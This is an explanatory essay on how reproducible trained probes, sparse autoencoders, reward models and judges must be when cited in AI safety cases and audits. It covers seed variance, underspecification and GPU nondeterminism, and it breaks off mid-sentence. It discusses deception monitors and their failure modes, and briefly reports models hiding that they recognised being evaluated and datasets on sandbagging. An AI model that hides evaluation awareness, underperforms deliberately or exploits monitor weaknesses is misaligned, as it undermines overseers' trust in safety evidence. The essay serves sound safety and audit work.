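# Reproducibility requirements for learned artefacts cited in safety cases and audit files

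## What is a learned artefact, and how does it become evidence in a safety case?

A learned artefact is a tool that developers produce by training and then use to gather evidence about the safety of an AI system. Examples include a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state and raises an alarm when an answer looks deceptive, and a second language model that grades the first one's answers. Training usually starts from random numbers and draws on a limited sample of data, so a team that trains the same tool twice may get two tools that disagree about some of the answers. This matters when a developer uses the results from one such tool as part of its case to a regulator, an auditor or its own board that a system is safe enough. A reproducibility requirement obliges the developer to show how much of the finding would hold if it repeated the work.

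### Safety cases and audit files

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), following a British defence standard, defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The practice formally entered the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) links the rise of safety cases to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that fixed design rules did not push developers to assess the safety of their systems comprehensively.

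Buhl and colleagues split a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and they sketch one for a present-day language model. The objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model lacks the abilities it would need to cause such an event. The evidence includes evaluation reports, forecasts of later improvement, and a report from outside red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its faults. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds, and it already includes a learned artefact, an AI assistant that monitors activity and flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. They treat the system as unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly that it is safe.

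A safety case needs an argument that connects its evidence to its claims. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests on evidence with no argument in between. A safety case that cites a trained detector can easily have the same gap. Suppose the claim is that deceptive answers rarely reach users unnoticed, and the evidence is a good test score. The argument must then include reasons to think that the test answers resemble real ones and that the detector responds to deception rather than, say, a nervous tone. It must also cover what staff do when an alarm goes off. AISI points out that people can trust negative evidence, such as a search that finds nothing, only if they have positive reasons to think the search was reliable.

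Feakins and colleagues also want a safety case to cover the whole life of a system. They compare AI with aerospace, where a system is safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not merely because aircraft did not crash in tests. If that is right, the case should include how a team made its detector (how many versions it trained, and which it threw away) as well as the final score. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective.

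An audit file is the set of documents that a developer keeps for, or hands to, an auditor or regulator so that an outsider can check its work, whereas a safety case is meant to persuade. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for instance, describes the Frontier Compliance Framework that the company keeps for its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Buhl and colleagues list the evaluation script among their examples of evidence. An auditor who receives the script and the finished detector can rerun the test, but retraining the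 detector would also require the training code, the training data and access to the model that the detector reads.

### Four kinds of artefact

Developers build such tools partly because they may learn less from reading a model's text than they used to. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, is therefore working on monitors that inspect activations, the lists of numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into words, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) is similarly cautious about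 monitoring in general, because many of the techniques are new and researchers understand their limits poorly.

A probe is a small classifier that takes in activations. In the simplest version, the linear probe, training finds a list of weights $w$ and an offset $b$ from texts that carry a label such as "deceptive" or "honest". The probe multiplies the activation $x_j$ of each token (a word or piece of a word) by the weights, averages over the $n$ tokens, and uses the logistic function $\sigma$ to turn the result into a score between 0 and 1:

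$$s = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j + b\right)$$

If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the probe raises an alarm. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained similar probes, mostly with more elaborate formulas, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind has put into user-facing versions of Gemini. Probes are cheap to run because the monitored model computes its activations anyway. The best ones performed comparably to a full language model acting as the classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the price.

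A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, also takes in activations, but it trains on unlabelled data. Training finds a large dictionary of directions $d_i$, called features, such that a weighted sum of a few of them comes close to the original activation: $x \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$, with nearly all the $a_i$ equal to zero. The SAE therefore represents each activation as a short list of active features. A person or another model then reads the texts that activate a feature and gives it a name, such as "deception". Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic used SAE features to study the model's evaluation awareness, meaning its recognition that it was in a test. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* presents this work as an influential case study.

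An SAE's training objective does not include feature labels, so a low reconstruction error is no evidence that "deception" is the right label. Other methods have the same problem. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated and did not say so. The training rewards good reconstruction but does not explicitly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers corroborated the audit findings with independent methods.

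In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata doubts that researchers need a second model such as an SAE. The paper's working hypothesis is that most neurons in the original network are understandable as they stand. If this holds up, it would remove the second model's random training run from the chain of evidence.

A reward model takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. It is trained on comparisons in which a rater sees two responses, A and B, and picks the better one. In the usual formulation, training adjusts the scores $r$ so that the probability of a rater preferring A is $\sigma(r(A) - r(B))$. Developers mostly use these scores to train the main model, so a reward model more often shapes the system under discussion than tests it. This also makes the reward model harder to see from outside. Anthropic reports that crowd workers help improve its models through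 "preference selection", which is the standard source of data for a reward model, but its account of the training process does not mention one. This is weaker documentation than exists for probes. If a second reward model scored responses differently, the difference would affect the audit file only through the main model's behaviour.

A judge takes a transcript and grading instructions and outputs a verdict or a score. Some developers train a judge for the purpose. Others only prompt an existing language model, so they have nothing of their own to retrain with a new seed, and the closest equivalent is to change the model or the prompt. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a prompted judge in production at Anthropic. After each response, an added instruction prompts Claude to assess the conversation it has just had, including the type of harm,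 if any, and a priority for human review. With Claude Fable 5, at a 1% false-positive rate, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

Developers also chain these tools together. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readouts connected awareness of being in a test to a concrete choice by the model. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Changing either the interpretability tools or the judge could change these percentages. I would not read much into a one-point gap between two models without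 knowing how much the results vary between runs of the pipeline.

### Rerun, exact repeat and replication

A seed is the number that starts a random number generator. It fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Suppose a team trains a probe with seed 7 on 4,000 labelled answers, then tests it on 200 deceptive answers held out of training. The probe flags 190 of them, or 95%. The table gives invented results for several ways the team could repeat the work.

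| Term | What the team does | Result | What a surprise would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Applies the same frozen probe to the same 200 answers | 190 flagged | An error in the test script or the report |
| Exact repeat | Trains again with the same code, the same 4,000 answers and seed 7 | The same probe, so 190 flagged | A missing detail in the record, or hardware and software that do not behave identically |
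| Replication | Trains again with seed 8, or on 4,000 new answers | 178 flagged | A finding that depended on one lucky draw |

A result can pass a rerun and an exact repeat perfectly and still replicate poorly. Seed 7 may have happened to produce a good result, and reusing it will produce that result again.

Official texts use the word "reproducibility" for different rows of this table. In a 2019 report, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine used it for obtaining consistent results from the same data, code and methods, which covers reruns and exact repeats. The international vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement, uses it for agreement between measurements made under changed conditions, such as different operators, places and instruments, which is closer to replication. A developer could therefore satisfy a "reproducibility" clause under one definition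 and fail it under the other, so it helps to check which operation the clause requires.

### What one sentence about a probe leaves open

Suppose a developer writes in its audit file, "The probe catches 95% of deceptive answers at a 1% false alarm rate," meaning that the probe raises an alarm on 1% of honest answers. These two rates don't determine how often an alarm is correct, because that also depends on how common deception is. If one answer in a thousand is deceptive, a million answers will produce 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 9% of alarms will be correct.

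A reader of that sentence also cannot tell:

- How many answers the developer tested. If the probe caught 95 out of 100, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 98%. With 950 out of 1,000 it narrows to between 93.5% and 96%.
- Who decided which answers were deceptive. The 78% that Zhang and colleagues report measures agreement with a stronger classifier, and a harmful conversation that both tools overlook does not count against it.
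- What sort of answers they were. Kramár and colleagues report errors separately for four kinds of harmless traffic and five kinds of attack. They found that probes trained on short texts generalise badly to long ones, a weakness that a single average could hide.
- Where the threshold came from. Kramár and colleagues set theirs on validation data that differs from the test data. If the developer in the example did the same, 1% might be the rate it aimed for during tuning and not the rate it later observed.
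- How many probes the team trained before it chose this one. Kramár and colleagues found high variance between seeds, particularly for non-linear probes, and recommend training many and picking a good one. This is sensible engineering, but it means that the chosen probe is probably better than a typical product of the same method.
- Which version of the model the probe reads. Anthropic takes snapshots of a model at various points in training. A probe that a team fitted to an early snapshot may meet different activations in the released model.
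- Whether the probe works alone. In one arrangement that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to a language model. The error rate of the whole safeguard then differs from that of the probe.
- Whether the 95% describes this one frozen probe or the method that produced it. More testing can settle a claim about the probe in use, whereas a claim about the method calls for new probes.

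## Which claims need retraining, and which only need retesting?

Whether a developer has to retrain its probe depends on whether its claim is about that probe or about the method that produced it. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) makes this distinction for machine learning generally, separating questions about a classifier from questions about the learning algorithm that produces it.

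One of Dietterich's examples is a company that trains a classifier to sort blood cells and sells it as part of an instrument. Customers need to know the accuracy of that one classifier. Another example is an e-mail program that keeps relearning its junk filter from the messages each user flags. The seller can't test the filters that users will end up with, so it needs to know how well the learning algorithm's filters usually work.

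### Four kinds of claim

A file claim is a claim about one frozen artefact, like the classifier in the blood-cell instrument. It needs a test on labelled examples that weren't used to train the artefact or choose its threshold. The seed-7 probe flagged 190 of 200 deceptive answers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 97% for its detection rate. How the probe was produced doesn't matter here, and Dietterich remarks that a classifier could just as well come from interviewing an expert.

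An exception arises when labelled examples are scarce, because a team may want to train on all of them, which leaves none for a fresh test. The team then usually relies on cross-validation. It splits the data into, say, ten parts, trains ten probes that each leave out a different part, and tests each probe on the part it did not see. The team will not use any of these ten probes, so their average score describes the training method (with slightly less data), and the team has to assume that its final probe is typical of what the method produces. A claim in the file that rests on cross-validation is therefore partly a claim about the training method.

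A procedure claim is a claim about what a training method produces whenever someone runs it. It needs several retrained artefacts, because the score now has two sources of variation. Suppose the true catch rate varies between training runs with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ around an average of $p$, and the team tests one probe on $n$ deceptive answers. The variance of the measured catch rate is then approximately

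$$\sigma_{\text{train}}^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

A larger test set shrinks only the second term. If $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is 3 percentage points and $p$ is 95%, going from 200 test answers to 2,000 only reduces the standard deviation of the score from about 3.4 points to 3.0.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) observed this effect in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*. They fine-tuned a speech-recognition system built on a language model with six different seeds, and calculated the ratio between its error rates for the worst-served and best-served accent groups. When they replaced a test set of 2,333 recordings with a better balanced one of 8,998, the confidence interval for a single run became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22.

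Retraining also has to vary the choices that most affect performance. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares deception probes from many training setups. The choice of instruction pair, which told the model to be honest or deceptive, explained about 71% of the variance in performance, while the choice of training facts explained less than 5%. A team that changes only the seed can therefore make a procedure claim about the instruction pair it used, but little beyond that.

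Some procedure claims are too precise to replicate. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned five copies of each model on each dataset, changing only the seed. For every combination of model and dataset, the fine-tuned models were substantially more harmful than the original. But in the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. The results therefore support the claim that fine-tuning on this data makes the model more harmful, but not the claim that it raises the score to 0.82.

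A content claim is a claim that an artefact reveals something about the model under study, for example that the model has an internal representation of deception. If the finding really is about the model, an artefact trained independently on the same model should usually reveal it too. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measure this for sparse autoencoders as the probability that a matching feature reappears in another training run. They warn that a feature can look interpretable without being reproducible.

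Reappearance across runs isn't enough to establish a content claim, because the same error can occur in every run. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a linear probe on role-play scenarios and tested it on three other datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two sets about insider trading and 0.606 on one about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The directions the probe weighted most heavily appeared to encode surface features of the role-play texts. Yoo and Skapars did not vary the seed, but doing so would probably have made no difference. A regularised linear probe like theirs has a single best solution for a given dataset, so a new seed should give practically the same direction and the same weakness. A content claim about deception therefore needs replication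 on different training texts and some independent evidence that the label is right.

An absence claim is a claim that a search found nothing and that this shows there is nothing to find. Feakins and colleagues complain that much of the work on safety cases for frontier AI relies on this kind of reasoning, in that it presents a system as safe because the developer cannot find problems with it at deployment. How much an empty search is worth depends on the probability $h$ that the search would have found the problem if it existed. Suppose the developer starts out with a probability $\pi$ that the problem exists, and the search never produces a false finding. After an empty search, the probability is

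$$\frac{\pi(1-h)}{\pi(1-h) + (1-\pi)}$$

If $\pi$ is 20%, an empty search lowers the probability to about 1% when $h$ is 95%, but only to 11% when $h$ is 50%.

One training run is poor evidence about $h$. If only half of seeds produce a dictionary that contains the relevant feature, a search that relies on finding it in a single dictionary cannot have an $h$ above 50%, however carefully staff read the features. A developer could estimate $h$ by planting a known problem in a test model, repeating the whole search with independently trained artefacts, and counting the successes. The estimate would be somewhat optimistic if planted problems are easier to find than natural ones.

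The table shows the earlier sentence, "The probe catches 95% of deceptive answers at a 1% false alarm rate," rewritten as each kind of claim. The audit in the last row is invented too.

| Kind of claim | The sentence, rewritten | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|
| File | "The seed-7 probe, at its current threshold, catches 95% of deceptive answers like those in our test set and raises an alarm on 1% of honest ones." | The number of test answers of each kind, intervals for both rates, and a record that the team fixed the threshold before it saw these answers |
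| Procedure | "Our training method produces probes that catch about 95% of deceptive answers at a 1% false alarm rate." | Scores from other probes (seed 8 caught only 89%), and a list of what the team varied between runs |
| Content | "The probe catches 95% of deceptive answers because it reads the model's own representation of deception." | Probes trained independently on other texts that pick out the same direction, and a test that separates deception from, say, a nervous tone |
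| Absence | "The probe raised 100 alarms on 10,000 audit answers and reviewers dismissed them all, so the model did not deceive anyone." | The catch rates of several retrained probes on the sorts of deception that the audit was meant to find |

### The objection that developers deploy only one file

An engineer might object that retraining is irrelevant because users only ever encounter one file. If seed 8 gives a worse probe, nobody ships it, so its errors can't hurt anyone. Averaging those errors into the safety case would make it describe the real safeguard less accurately. Kramár and colleagues, for instance, kept only the best of 100 seeds of each probe design, judged by validation loss. If a regulator asked for the average of all 100, the result wouldn't describe any actual product. The money spent on retraining could also buy more test answers, which are direct evidence about the probe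 in use.

For file claims, this seems largely right, provided that the test answers resemble those the probe will be used on and that neither the probe nor the model it reads changes afterwards. Results from other seeds then matter mainly when the test is small, because they can give reason to suspect that an unusually high score was partly luck. A developer in this position should probably spend its budget on test answers.

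The objection does not apply to content and absence claims. A developer may use a sparse autoencoder to learn about a model in an audit before release, and never deploy the autoencoder. It therefore matters a great deal whether training it with another seed would have led to a different conclusion.

The objection also does not cover every claim in the file, because developers usually want to make claims about answers that their test did not include. A probe may have to work on new topics, in longer conversations, or against users who try to evade it. The developer is then assuming that a probe that scores well on the test will also behave well elsewhere, and there is a fair amount of evidence against that assumption.

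### Equal scores, different behaviour

Earlier researchers had noticed that equally good models can differ, but the standard reference is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). In that paper, a training pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Arbitrary details such as the seed then determine which model it returns. If the models behave differently on other data, the developer gets one behaviour or another by chance.

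D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this difference, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. For example, using invented values, $\beta = 0.5$ with $D = 5$ gives a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so does $\beta = 0.4$ with $D = 10$. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but the infected share of the population peaks at about 23% with the first and about 40% with the second. An algorithm that fits only the early data may return either pair, depending on where it starts its search.

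To look for the same problem in large networks, they trained a model many times, changing only a small detail such as the seed. They confirmed that the models scored nearly the same on ordinary test data, then ran stress tests, which use inputs that differ from the training data in some practically relevant way. They looked at how much the stress-test scores varied, whether the ordinary score predicted them, and whether the differences between models were systematic or noise.

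In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different seeds. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. Pairs of copies gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary images, even though their overall scores were almost identical, and to 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in unusual settings.

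The evidence of underspecification is the spread between the copies, not the drop from 75.9% to 19.7%. All the copies did badly on pixelated images, so a developer could have discovered the drop with a single copy. D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failure, where the training data favour the wrong solution. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. The ink was a good predictor in the training data, so retrained classifiers would probably use it too. Replication with new seeds can reveal underspecification, but it will tend to miss a shortcut that every run learns. Yoo and Skapars's role-play probe is arguably closer to the ink case.

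Ginjala and colleagues found a similar pattern in their speech model. They trained its adapters (small trainable parts added to a mostly frozen model) on 460 hours of audiobooks, using six seeds. The seeds' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobook speech, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a public collection of speech from many speakers. A developer who chose the seed with the best audiobook score would have chosen the worst of the six on Common Voice. A version with a decoder four times as large showed the same pattern less strongly, with spreads across three seeds of 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

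Ginjala and colleagues found that using more, and more varied, training data reduced the effect of the seed relative to that of a deliberate design choice, how strongly the system compresses audio. With 460 hours of clean speech, the seed produced more variation than compression in 23 of 30 fairness comparisons. After they added 500 hours of harder recordings, it did so in only 6. They could not establish whether the variety or the quantity of the new data caused the change. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, report that language models trained from different seeds come to agree faster and more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones, which is compatible with either explanation. If this carries over to probes, retrained probes should disagree most about kinds of deception that are rare in the training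 data.

These results come from whole models and adapters, and a linear probe has far fewer ways to fit its data. There is less direct evidence for probes, but it supports the same conclusion. When Kramár and colleagues picked a seed by validation loss, another seed often did much better on their deliberately different test data.

If a developer with one well-tested probe can obtain the new kind of input, it should test the probe on it. This shows how the deployed probe behaves, whereas retraining only shows how far probes with similar scores can diverge. If the developer can't obtain such inputs, or doesn't know what they will be, it can still run a few retrained probes on whatever unusual data it has. If their results varied widely, the ordinary test score would be weak evidence of behaviour on unusual inputs, and the safety case should not rely on it there. Similar results would be only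 mildly reassuring, because all the probes may share a fault.

Other seeds can also matter for individual decisions. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) consider systems that help decide, for instance, who gets a job interview. They argue that if equally accurate models give conflicting answers about a person, the deployed model's answer about that person is unreliable, even though nobody uses the other models. Although the EU AI Act does not state such a rule, they interpret it as requiring providers of high-risk systems to report performance for specific persons as well as overall. They suggest disagreement between retrained models as a measure.

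Two probes that each miss 10 of 200 deceptive answers may miss the same 10, or they may miss entirely different ones and so disagree on 20. If they disagree, a developer could send the disputed answers to a human reviewer and possibly catch all 200, which it could not do if it had trained only one probe.

### When the monitored model changes

The engineer's objection also assumes that the model behind the probe stays fixed. Developers update their models regularly, and each update may change the activations. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open-weight models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and prompts that call for refusal. Duan then froze the probes, updated the models in twelve ways and retested the probes, covering 2,520 combinations of model, probe and update.

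Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, did little damage. None of the 840 quantized combinations made a probe unusable, which Duan defines as scoring below 0.70 on the same scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fine-tuning did much more damage. Depending on the method, between 43% and 54% of the probes lost at least 0.05, and about 14% became unusable. The damage also depended heavily on the probe's purpose. Across all updates, 57% of the tests of personal-information probes showed a large drop, compared with 8% for refusal probes.

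A claim in the file about how a probe performs on the original model isn't reliable evidence of how it performs on a fine-tuned one, so the developer has to at least retest the probe. If the probe has become stale, the developer can retrain it. In a sample of 42 cases, retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also tried a less demanding repair, which keeps the probe unchanged and fits a mathematical map from the new activations back to the old ones. This was sufficient in all 111 cases that needed repair. However, the map is a newly fitted part of the monitor, so the monitor's old test score no longer applies.

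If the developer fully tests the new probe after every update and before release, each version has its own file claim and nobody needs a procedure claim. A procedure claim is needed when a safety case approves future updates in advance, for example with a commitment to retrain the probe on each new version and carry on. The developer is then vouching for probes that do not exist yet, as Dietterich's e-mail company does for its future filters, and the current probe's score is only one data point about the method that will produce them.

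## Why do two training runs differ, and can a run be repeated exactly?

The strength of a procedure claim depends on how much a method's artefacts differ from one another. Some of this difference comes from random choices in the training program, which a seed controls. The hardware can also make two runs differ, even if they use the same seed.

### Where the differences come from

| Source | What differs between two runs | Does reusing the seed remove the difference? |
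|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | The random numbers with which the network starts | Yes, on the same kind of processor |
| Data order | Which examples the network sees together, and when | Yes, unless the order also depends on the number of machines |
| Dropout | Which parts of the network the program temporarily switches off at each step, to prevent overfitting | Yes, on the same kind of processor |
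| Data sampling | Which examples the team happened to collect | No, if the team collects new ones |
| Hyperparameter search | Which settings, such as the learning rate, the team ends up with | Only if a seeded program runs the search |
| Hardware and software | The order in which the processor adds numbers | No |

The kind of processor matters because the same seed produces a different sequence of random numbers on an ordinary processor (CPU), an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) and an Apple GPU (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026, *OPEN-1B*).

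An early warning about seeds came from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained one algorithm ten times to make a simulated animal run, changing only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the group averages differed significantly (p = 0.0016). This difference could have been mistaken for an improvement in the algorithm.

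In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues compared sources of variance between training runs on five tasks, varying one source at a time with 200 seeds for each. Resampling the data caused the most variance. The starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as data order. Repeating the hyperparameter search added about as much variance as the starting weights, so a team that tunes its method once and then varies only the seed will underestimate the variance.

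Bouthillier and colleagues tested each model on the examples that its resampled training set had left out, so the test examples changed along with the training data. On the three classification tasks, a formula that accounts only for test-sampling error gave a spread close to the one they observed. Much of the apparent effect of resampling the data may therefore be chance variation in the choice of test examples, which a larger test set would reduce.

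With the data held fixed, the sources of variation appear to have much more similar effects. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small image classifier 100 times for each source. Whichever source they varied, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points around 90%, and pairs of models disagreed on about 10.6% of the test images. This was true even when the only source was cuDNN, an Nvidia software library whose tiny rounding differences no seed controls. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a similar pattern for language models with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both changed, though each figure comes from only five runs.

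Summers and Dinneen changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent and kept everything else the same. After three passes through the data, the two versions had accuracies of 41% and 31%. Both ended up at about 90%, but when Summers and Dinneen repeated the experiment with other weights, the final models varied roughly as much as models trained with different seeds. So retraining a network with the same seed, on hardware that rounds slightly differently each time, can change it about as much as changing the seed.

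This instability only affected networks with more than one layer. A linear model given the same tiny change stayed close to its original training path throughout. A linear probe should therefore be about as safe from rounding differences as from a change of seed, but sparse autoencoders, reward models and non-linear probes lack this protection.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how the timing of a small change affects the outcome of training. They copied an image classifier during training, altered one copy slightly, and trained both copies with identical randomness from there. Altering one weight at the very start reliably led to a different solution, meaning that blending the two finished networks gave a worse one. The same alteration had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training. Fine-tuning was also generally more stable, since it starts from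 a network that is already trained. That is somewhat reassuring for reward models, which developers usually make by fine-tuning a language model. However, longer pre-training sometimes made language models less stable during fine-tuning, so a developer cannot assume that fine-tuning will be stable.

### How much language models vary

Like D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers, language models with similar average scores can disagree on many individual answers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent between seeds, but the models' individual answers agreed at only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the ten largest models were also clear outliers, with sudden jumps in their training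 loss, so a team that trained only one model of that size could have ended up with an outlier.

It is not clear that larger models vary less between runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even with the data in the same order.

Whether such variation changes a conclusion depends on the size of the effect. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web text for training, with five seeds each. The average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations below 0.004, and every run with the better method beat every run with the other. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a 3-billion-parameter model benefits from some initial training on artificial data. The direction of the effect was the same in all three seeds for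 every category of downstream task. On a grammar test, however, the effect was small and ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across seeds, so a team that ran only one seed could have reported either harm or benefit.

Fine-tuning runs can also differ widely. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes repeated fine-tuning with the same data and settings but different seeds. The variation between runs was roughly twice the usual error bar for a test of about 1,000 questions, which was ±3.4 percentage points.

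### Why the order of addition matters

In ordinary arithmetic, the order in which one adds three numbers makes no difference. On a computer it can, as an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0$$

$$0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

The computer keeps only about 16 significant digits of each number. In the first line it rounds $10^{20} + 0.1$ to $10^{20}$, so the 0.1 is lost. In the second line the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 is kept. Most rounding errors are far smaller than this, but a neural network performs a huge number of additions, and a small error early on can affect everything after it.

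A GPU is fast because it splits a long sum among many cores and combines their partial sums. In some operations, each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The order of addition therefore depends on which cores finish first, which can change from one run to the next. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large open-weight Chinese model, this mainly occurs in the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to change each weight.

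A finished language model has no backward pass, and Thinking Machines Lab found that its operations usually give identical results for identical inputs. But a server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the GPU may divide up its sums differently for a batch of 4 than for a batch of 5, so the answer to one request can depend on how busy the server is. The contents of the other requests don't seem to matter. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports experiments in which changing those contents never affected the output, but changing the batch size sometimes did.

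Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the model always choosing its most probable next token. The 1,000 responses included 80 different versions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

Even a rerun of a frozen probe may therefore give slightly different results. If the team processes the same 200 deceptive answers in batches of a different size, the activations may shift a little, and an answer with a score very near the threshold could cross it. A rerun might then flag 189 or 191 answers instead of the original 190 without anyone having made a mistake.

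Evaluations that make a model write long answers are more sensitive to small numerical differences, because one changed token affects all the later ones. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which changes to the batch size and to the number and generation of GPUs moved the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model by up to nine percentage points. More precise arithmetic reduces this variation, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) recommends 32-bit numbers to anyone who reports a single run.

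### Repeating a run exactly

A training run is much easier to repeat exactly on the same machine than on a different one. On the same machine, a team needs to fix the seeds, the data order, the batch sizes, the number of GPUs and the versions of all the software, and use only operations that add numbers in a fixed order. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, has a deterministic mode that substitutes such operations where they exist and otherwise stops with an error. Yang and colleagues note that the mode's guarantee covers only one release on one platform, and that updating the GPU's driver can change results even if the program doesn't change.

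Deterministic mode does not guarantee an exact repeat either. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports an experiment in which repeated runs of a language model matched exactly at only 30% of positions, and deterministic mode did not fix this. A single cuDNN routine caused the mismatches, and turning it off made the runs match at every position without slowing them down. A team that wants to claim exact repeatability should therefore repeat the run and compare the results rather than rely on a configuration setting.

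Small artefacts may be easier to reproduce exactly. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that, with all the random choices fixed, training on a CPU gave identical models every time, while GPU runs diverged within 100 steps. A probe is small enough to train on a CPU. If the developer does so and saves the training activations, an auditor can probably reproduce the probe without running the large model.

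The cost in speed varies widely:

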